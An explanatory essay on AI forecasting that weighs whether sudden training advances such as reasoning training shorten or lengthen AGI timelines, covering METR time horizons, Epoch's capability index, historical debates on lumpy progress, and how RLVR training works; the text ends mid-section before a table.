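# Whether sudden training gains in AI agents shorten or lengthen timelines to artificial general intelligence

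## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do most of the thinking work people do. AI agents pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They have often improved in jumps, when developers introduced a new training method or trained a much larger model, but weaknesses in memory and planning remained after each jump. Some forecasters conclude from these weaknesses that AGI is far off. Others think one more training advance could fix them.

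### Agents and how developers train them

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model produces text specifying an action, such as running a program. Software then carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats. The software around the model is called the scaffold, and it supplies tools, instructions and often a place to keep notes.

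Improvements in a scaffold can be mistaken for improvements in the model. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the change in practical coding ability between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds of Anthropic and OpenAI. If that is right, part of the leap programmers experienced that year came from scaffolds rather than training.

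Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the larger stage, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The result is called the base model. Developers track this stage by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits it with gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that it is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear.

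Ordinary use does not change a trained model. During a task, the model works from its context window, the text it can consider at once. When the text no longer fits, the scaffold must drop, summarise or store some of it elsewhere. Models largely lack continual learning, the lasting improvement a human worker gets from doing a job. Claude's attempts to play Pokémon in 2025 made this weakness familiar to a wide audience.

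Memory and agency are therefore hard to separate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of the state of things, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors over repeated interactions. In its running example, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of those actions had outside effects. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Counting the steps would not show which ones mattered. Step counts can also overstate an agent's ability, since repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty.

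### Two meanings of AGI

In its broad sense, AGI means AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed attaching a duration to the term instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-month AGI as one that outperforms most knowledgeable humans who have a month of working hours, about 167, to do the same task. Ngo argued that such a system would necessarily beat people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries.

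A system that could carry out any month-long project from a written brief, but forgot everything afterwards, would satisfy Ngo's definition but not the broad one. It would only ever have to hold a month's worth of material, and a large context window with good notes might be enough for that. The broad definition requires more because much cognitive work draws on years spent with one employer, codebase or set of clients. Such familiarity may save a lot of time. In a side experiment by Kwa and colleagues, which used problems from their own organisation's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

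The difference is one of degree. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their target partly because new employees begin to finish onboarding around then, so an AI that could do a month's work might also pick up context as a new colleague does. Still, someone forecasting Ngo's milestone can treat memory as a storage problem with an upper limit, while the broad milestone seems to require learning indefinitely.

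### How METR computes a time horizon

Forecasters most often extrapolate a measure called the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a set of tasks, finds out which of those tasks an AI agent can do, and reports the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

In the original study by Kwa and colleagues, the set held 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longest, speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful ones, an average that a single very slow attempt cannot dominate. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and software marked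 the results. To an agent's successes and failures METR fits a logistic curve:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. The fitting procedure chooses h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Success falls gradually, so a model's 80% horizon is only a quarter to a sixth of its 50% horizon.

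Most tests of AI use questions that few people can answer. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein points out that models could solve olympiad mathematics and still fail at chores slightly harder than booking a flight. Measuring tasks instead by how long they take a suitable expert leaves much of the required expertise out of the measure, and Rein hopes that what remains is closer to agency.

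A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent takes, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks and is not 50% on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

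Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, states that by November 2026 the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

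The main limit is that the tasks are cleaner than most real work. They are self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check, whereas a job usually involves other people and goals that nobody has fully spelled out. METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks, including one that required models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to five doublings, or about three years at the old rate.

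### How Epoch merges benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI takes a different route. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so an average would mislead. Epoch instead assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

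score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a slope of one, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, and a model one unit below scores 27%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that share no tests through other models that share tests with both. It then rescales the units for convenience. METR's curve has the same shape, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to do it, while the ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores.

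A steady trend therefore adds points to the ECI but multiplies the time horizon. The curve also reaches 100% only at infinity, so perfect scores need special treatment. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) describes a revision meant to make the index's uncertainty estimates more reliable. Tim H (2026) soon objected, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, that the treatment of perfect scores affects the result.

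A single number also hides uneven ability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks when it took first place on the index with 166. It scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A model could in principle climb the index for years by improving at mathematics and code without getting any better at remembering.

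### From a gain to a date

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of some milestone. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. A forecast of capability at a fixed date is also a probability distribution, but over capability levels. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon at the end of that year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the median as 24 hours, the 20th percentile as about 15 and the 80th as about 40. Cotra set the median above the somewhat less than 20 hours implied by the seven-month trend because the recent pace might last. Within two months, a new model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours had made the forecast look much too low.

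The uncertainty in that forecast was largely about the rate of progress, which matters because reaching a distant target takes many doublings. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon needs log₂ 167, or about 7.4, doublings to reach 167 hours, which would take about 52 months at seven months per doubling. An advance can shorten the wait by raising the horizon once, after which the old rate resumes, or by speeding up every later doubling.

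| Case | Doublings left | Months per doubling | Months to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance | 7.4 | 7 | 52 |
| One-off fourfold gain | 5.4 | 7 | 38 |
| Lasting faster trend | 7.4 | 4 | 30 |
| Both | 5.4 | 4 | 22 |

The one-off gain saves two doublings, or 14 months, however far away the target is. The faster trend saves three months on every remaining doubling, so it matches the one-off gain when the target is a little under five doublings away and saves more beyond that. A model that already handles 40-hour tasks is about two doublings short of 167 hours, so a one-off fourfold gain would cover nearly all of the remaining distance. Even at 167 hours, the model would be handling a month of software tasks, which Kwa and colleagues distinguish from Ngo's one-month AGI.

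Measurement errors affect the level of time horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every seven months, that factor moves the timeline by about eight months in either direction, which is tolerable. It is less safe to assume that every doubling is equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anyone who projected the speed of progress from 3 to 30 minutes onto longer tasks would have overestimated later progress.

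Neither kind of advance makes AGI arrive later, but a forecast can move later if the forecaster counted on a faster trend and the gain turns out to be one-off. Suppose the horizon in the example goes from one hour to four in eight months. A forecaster who takes this as a new four-month doubling time expects to reach the target in another 22 months. If progress then returns to the old rate, the remaining wait is 38 months. The forecast has lengthened by 16 months, but without the advance the remaining wait would have been 44 months. Someone who hears only that timelines have lengthened could easily conclude that the advance delayed AGI.

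When a jump has just happened, the data rarely show which kind it was. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November 2026, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A single point above the trend fits either reading. In the same month, two other accelerations drew opposite interpretations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, interpreted a sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining as two years of delayed research arriving at once. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read a doubled pace of progress at Anthropic as the possible start of compounding growth. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, saw both effects in the Anthropic evidence, with the full automation of AI research now closer and the field approaching it faster.

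A forecast also lengthens when a weakness outlasts an advance that was supposed to remove it. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a bigger round of reinforcement learning will fix agents' memory and bring AGI in three years, or that memory needs a separate discovery and AGI is ten years off. The average wait is 6.5 years. After the training, agents improve at much else but still forget. If the forecaster now gives the first possibility a one-in-five chance, the average rises to 8.6 years, counted from the same starting date.

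## Before 2024: many small improvements or a few large insights

A forecaster who thinks that agents' memory needs a separate discovery has to guess how often such discoveries happen. Writers on AI disagreed about this long before agents were useful. If progress consists of many small improvements, forecasters should be able to anticipate AGI by extending a trend line. If it depends on a few large insights, AGI could arrive well ahead of the trend, or a missing idea could delay it for decades. The original dispute was mainly about how abruptly AI would overtake people and whether one team could get far ahead of the others, but the same arguments are relevant to when AGI will arrive.

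### Hanson's case for small improvements

The economist Robin Hanson calls progress lumpy when it comes in a few large packages. He first debated the lumpiness of AI progress in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the two debated again in 2011.

*How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, starts from research on innovation in general, which finds that most of the value comes from many small innovations. Hanson argues that computer science and AI have followed the same pattern, although nuclear weapons and the origin of humans are exceptions to it. A team that found one enormous improvement might leap far ahead of its rivals, but such improvements are rare.

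DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero seemed to count against this view. The program used none of what people had learned about Go, yet it played better than its predecessors. Yudkowsky cited it as evidence of lumpiness. Hanson replied that one big earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two large AI advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed testing whether AI research is unusually lumpy by checking whether its citations are unusually concentrated. In every field a few papers collect most of the citations, and the degree of inequality is remarkably similar across fields. Hanson expected AI to look ordinary but did not run the comparison. In a later note, Hanson acknowledged that the test would not work if citations depend on how an advance ranks within its field rather than on its size, because every field would then show the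 same pattern however uneven its progress. A commenter raised a different problem, which is that many of the small improvements behind the first nuclear bomb added nothing to its explosive yield until, together, they produced 22 kilotons.

According to *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away and unlikely to arrive without much warning. Progress through many small improvements would give warning, but it would not by itself imply a wait of a century, because small improvements can come quickly.

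### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated the question with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected continuous progress. They started from Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds".

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Natural selection equipped human ancestors to chip handaxes and outwit one another, yet much the same brains later built nuclear power plants. Evolution could add only a limited number of genes after the two lineages split, so Yudkowsky inferred that a small change in design can bring competence at a huge range of tasks all at once. On this view, the language models of 2021 had learned many shallow patterns, but no one had yet found the deeper kind of generality.

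An invention can also have most of its parts without having most of its effect. A system built on 19 of 20 critical insights could fall far short of 95% of the final system's ability. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission sets off an average of 0.999 further fissions but grows if the average is 1.001.

Yudkowsky also did not expect investors to know where to look. The decisive idea might be what the investor Peter Thiel calls a "secret", a truth that someone could discover but that few people yet know. Companies might spend fortunes on similar approaches to AGI while a small team pursued that idea, much as the Wright brothers did in aviation. Yudkowsky granted that AGI might instead come from many small innovations in plain view, but refused to treat that as the default.

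Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make AI systems useful, so the systems should gain general ability gradually, starting as soon as it helps. Large gains come easily only where few people have looked, because researchers at the frontier of a well-funded, crowded field have already taken the easy ones. In a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano attributed the rapid progress at Go to how little anyone had previously invested in it.

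The continuous progress Christiano expected could still be very fast. He thought that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that would separate their views. When they discussed Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, Christiano expected bad coding assistants followed by slightly less bad ones, with revenue starting below $10 million a year and then perhaps doubling annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. Christiano complained, with some justification, that a view compatible with both outcomes should get little credit for either. In a later exchange that November, Yudkowsky did offer a specific counterexample, EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000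 frames.

They also disagreed about the Transformer, the 2017 neural-network design behind today's language models. Yudkowsky asked whether its arrival would show up as a jump on graphs of AI performance, something researchers later measured. Christiano thought it would not, though he admitted he had only one graph in mind. Yudkowsky replied that a decisive technology might begin without a big jump on familiar tasks and then, as it grew, improve faster than its rivals on tasks that few people were yet studying.

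### Jumps in older technologies

The research group AI Impacts tried to find out how often technologies improve suddenly. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), researchers collected suspected cases from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, then looked for historical data on each one.

AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new design reaches 800. The gain of 200 would normally have taken 100 years, so the jump came 95 years early. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years as discontinuities and described those of at least a hundred as large. It called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure unmistakable.

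*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 discontinuities in 38 trends, caused by 63 events. Ten of those events produced large, robust discontinuities, among them the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the Pyramid of Djoser. At least one large, robust discontinuity appeared in 32% of the trends. In the average trend, these jumps occurred about once per thousand years and accounted for 14% of total progress. Neither of the two AI trends had a discontinuity of even ten years' progress. Chess programs improved very smoothly, and AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

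Because the researchers searched for jumps, their figures are a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower estimate. It counts 12 of 50 technologies as having big discontinuities and assumes that closer study would confirm a third of these, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%.

Grace also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, after a new class of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, the annual rise in the record temperature went from 0.41 degrees to 5.7. Other jumps were not followed by faster progress. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and some forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. Grace described the link between jumps and faster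 growth as a quick observation that still needed checking, but it suggests that forecasters should not assume by default that a jump is one-off.

Some jumps come from steady progress that crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. The first nonstop flight that year raised the speed record for crossing the ocean about fourfold. An agent's performance could jump in the same way if a task requires a minimum level of a skill that is improving gradually.

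### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published biological anchors, the most influential timeline forecast of the period. It treated progress as smooth. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* explains, Cotra estimated how much computation training an AGI would take, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Cotra then estimated how quickly developers would be able to afford that much computation, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The forecast centred on the 2050s.

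Cotra distinguished steady improvement in algorithms from breakthroughs that would make an otherwise impossible training run feasible. Cotra based the estimate of steady improvement mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. The forecast used a slower rate, with algorithms becoming about 30% more efficient each year, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system that nobody has built.

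John Crox later compared these assumptions with Epoch AI's data, which put the gain at 200% a year, a tripling. Combined with somewhat faster growth in computing power, this meant effective computation (computation adjusted for how efficiently developers use it) grew 10.7-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold. A thousandfold increase takes about 2.9 years at the faster rate, compared with 5.4 at the slower one. Using Epoch's numbers, Crox got 2030, whereas Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model had given a median of 2043.

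Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra was right to treat progress as smooth and measurable, but that one badly wrong rate made the forecast date wrong. The review finds no sign, as of 2026, of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected to overtake the forecast. Other critics doubt that the rest of the model was sound. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, objected to Cotra's estimate of how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain. The estimate drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, which would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Another commenter suspected that social pressure favoured a respectable date, and that Cotra would have adjusted other numbers to keep it. Astral Codex Ten replied that only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, which left little room for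 adjustment.

### Where the gains in language models came from

Much of the yearly tripling in training efficiency may come from the growing benefit of one discovery, the Transformer, rather than from a rapid stream of discoveries. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

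Researchers began with a small modern Transformer and undid individual improvements, measuring how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM, the design the Transformer replaced, gave a predicted 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

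To find the rest, they trained both designs at a range of sizes. If the old method needs computation C to reach some loss, the new one needs C/f(C), where f is the gain in efficiency. For most improvements f is roughly constant. For the Transformer it grows with C. At a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer, and at a better level it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² calculations, which matches the trend among notable models in 2023, though the very largest models used more:

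| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The largest figure is also the least certain, since the biggest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters and the result is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve. Better data might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap from the earlier estimate.

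If the result holds, both sides of the 2021 debate were partly right. One insight accounts for most of the measured gain, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But its advantage widened as training runs grew, so performance could have risen without a sudden jump, as Christiano guessed it would.

The result also makes it harder to tell a one-off gain from a faster trend. If developers adopted the Transformer, discovered nothing else and kept buying more computing power, their algorithms would still seem to improve every year when measured against the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of models would gain 63% a year against the LSTM and nothing against an ordinary Transformer. Cotra's forecast started from the methods of 2020, which already included the Transformer. The tripling that Crox substituted may therefore count some of the Transformer's benefit twice, in which case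 part of the forecast's error has another cause.

Data is one candidate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of published model recipes and public data sets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different data sets are not comparable. At their largest scale, better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Over six years, the model gains average about 24% a year, close to the 30% that Cotra assumed, and the data gains add about 51% a year.

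The comparison starts after the Transformer's arrival, so it excludes the largest advance, which came from model design. Patel and Han also think that much research on models made larger training runs possible, a benefit that measuring efficiency at small scale does not capture. Careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well.

Steven Byrnes reaches a similar division by a rougher method in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). A model called nanochat matches the performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but cost $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down into 8-fold from data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware.

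In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants have competed since May 2024 to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss in the shortest time. The data set is also fixed, so progress can't come from changing the data. Most records come from modest improvements, and Byrnes notes that one contestant gained 9% just by updating a standard software library. The clearest break in the trend comes at the twelfth record, which introduced a faster way of computing attention, the operation that lets a Transformer relate words to one another. Each doubling in the number of records cut training time by about 43% up to that point and by about 31% afterwards. This is what Christiano would expect of a crowded contest, where people find the easy gains first.

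### How often to expect a large advance

The jumps AI Impacts studied, each equal to a hundred years of progress, are too rare and too large to help much with AI timelines. When efficiency triples every year, a tenfold gain equals only about two years of progress. AI Impacts would not have counted a gain that small, but it could change a forecast considerably.

In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI companies frequently find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes of about 2-fold and once in a while of about 10-fold. One tenfold gain equals roughly thirteen 1.2-fold gains compounded. Hanson's pattern and Yudkowsky's can therefore coexist, with small improvements far more common and an occasional large one worth years of them.

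Since 2017, perhaps two publicly known advances have brought gains of at least tenfold. They are the Transformer and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training on automatically checkable tasks that produced the reasoning models of 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. Two advances seven years apart suggest a rate of one or two per decade. If they arrive at random, once every seven years on average, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 1 − e^(−3/7), or about 35%. At one per decade, the chance is 26%.

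Two cases picked in hindsight are weak evidence, and the rate could change. Patel and Han relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could test improvements to training data by themselves, which would speed up even progress made in small steps. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on computing power would make large advances harder to find as well as to use. A forecaster waiting specifically for better memory should also use a lower figure, because the next large advance may improve something else.

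### What pretraining studies can miss

An advance in agent skills might not show up in any of these experiments. Patel and Han's benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, which never require a model to act, notice a mistake and try something else. Small models cannot do most agent tasks at all, which is a problem because measuring an efficiency gain means comparing how much computation two methods need to reach the same result. If the older method never reaches it, there is nothing to compare. Byrnes accordingly lists RLVR and tool use among the changes that cannot be measured as efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method could make small models worse and large ones better, so researchers who tested it only on small models would discard it.

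Estimates that try to include later training stages are much higher but disputed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with enormous computation. The commenter expected the figure to be close to earlier estimates without those models.

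Broad measures of capability give firmer evidence that pretraining studies left something out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstructed history ends in 2023, and Patel and Han used data up to 2025 but tested only pretraining.

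## 2024 to early 2025: reasoning training and the first break in the trend

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He based this partly on trends in computing power and algorithms, expecting each to multiply effective computation about threefold a year, or roughly tenfold together. The rest of his argument relied on gains that these trends leave out, which he called "unhobbling".

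### The unhobbling argument

Aschenbrenner thought the models of 2024 had abilities they could not use. A chatbot had to answer a hard mathematics question immediately, without working through it first. It could barely operate a computer, and it began every conversation with no information about the user's company or its past projects, like a new employee in the first few minutes of the job. He expected developers to remove these limits and produce an agent that could join a company much as a remote worker does.

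The most specific prediction was about thinking time. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Aschenbrenner estimated that a model could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, whereas millions would amount to months. He suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan, notice errors and try another approach, which would make longer reasoning worthwhile. Three months later, OpenAI released a model trained in roughly this way.

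If a model already has an ability, removing whatever keeps it from using that ability produces a quick gain, but only once. If the model lacks the ability, developers have to create it, and how long that takes can't be read from the trend lines. Aschenbrenner's three examples have had different outcomes. Reasoning models addressed the lack of thinking time within months. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, though slowly and with many mistakes. The new-employee problem remains because models still largely lack continual learning.

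### o1 and o3

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project guesses that around 2023 or 2024 OpenAI began training its base models further with high-quality data and reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems. The resulting models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its main model at the time, solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, while o1 solved 74%.

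Planning also improved, at least in puzzles. In Blocksworld, a model must work out which moves will rearrange a set of blocks. An obfuscated version replaces the names of the moves with misleading words, so a model cannot rely on plans it has seen before. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* reports that o1-preview solved 52.8% of these obfuscated puzzles, while no earlier language model had solved more than 4.3%. The essay treats this as significant evidence that language models are capable of general reasoning. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2%, more than twice GPT-4o's score, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% without producing long reasoning. Blocksworld also leaves out much of what makes planning difficult in real jobs, since its rules are complete, its goal is fixed and everything fits in the context window.

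In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which it released the following April. The model solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while earlier models had solved about 2%. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, or 87.5% with far more computation.

The advance gave OpenAI only a short lead. Epoch AI found that o1 held first place on the ECI for a little over three months, the second-longest lead, after GPT-4's. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a working recipe in January 2025, well before that lead ended. The gain was large and came from a fairly secret idea, as Yudkowsky had expected, but rivals caught up quickly, as Hanson and Christiano had expected.

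### How RLVR works

DeepSeek's method is called group relative policy optimisation. Training begins with a base model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming exercises with tests.

The model first makes several attempts at the same problem, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the purest version of the method, made 16 attempts per problem during training.

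A program then checks each attempt's answer, but not its reasoning, and assigns a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek added a second reward, with equal weight, for formatting the response correctly.

The next step compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The advantage of attempt i is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the attempt's reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. Counting only the reward for correct answers, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect on training. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing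 from the problem.

Finally, training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The method limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. The cycle then repeats with new problems.

These steps explain some of the pattern in agents' abilities. Training can't strengthen anything until the model occasionally succeeds, so a better base model or easier practice problems can determine whether the method works at all. Every token in an attempt also receives the same advantage, which is crude but workable for a mathematics solution of a few thousand tokens. In a week-long project, a single verdict at the end would give the same credit to the decision that saved the project and to a mistake that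 happened not to matter, and that verdict would take far longer to obtain.

### What the extra training added

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a model's scores before and after this stage. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, solved 15.6% of the 2024 AIME problems. After RLVR, with no human-written reasoning to imitate, the resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 71.0%. When the researchers took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, the score rose to 86.7%. Responses also grew much longer during training because the model had learned to recheck its work and try alternatives.

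That comparison exaggerates the practical gain, because a base model has not yet learned to answer questions properly. DeepSeek-V3, the chatbot made from the same base, is a fairer starting point. The finished R1 went through more stages than R1-Zero, including training on written examples of reasoning, so the gains below are not purely from RLVR.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
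| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 90.2% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |

Among the tests with plenty of room for improvement, R1 gained least over V3 in software engineering, the area closest to an agent's work. DeepSeek explained that it had not used much reinforcement learning on such tasks because checking software takes a long time. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7 on the ECI. That 6.6-point gain is large for two models released less than a month apart. It equals about 13 months of progress at the rate of models without reasoning training, but is much less dramatic than the AIME result.

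DeepSeek also tried RLVR on a smaller base model, Qwen-32B, which reached 47.0% on the AIME. The same base model reached 72.6% when it was trained to imitate R1's written reasoning instead. A company with a weaker model could therefore get much of the benefit cheaply by copying a stronger one, which helps explain why o1's lead was short.

### Similar pretraining loss, different capability

A comparable measurement for OpenAI's models became possible only in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan also compared the losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index.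 The first two columns of figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of that reply, and the last column comes from Epoch AI.

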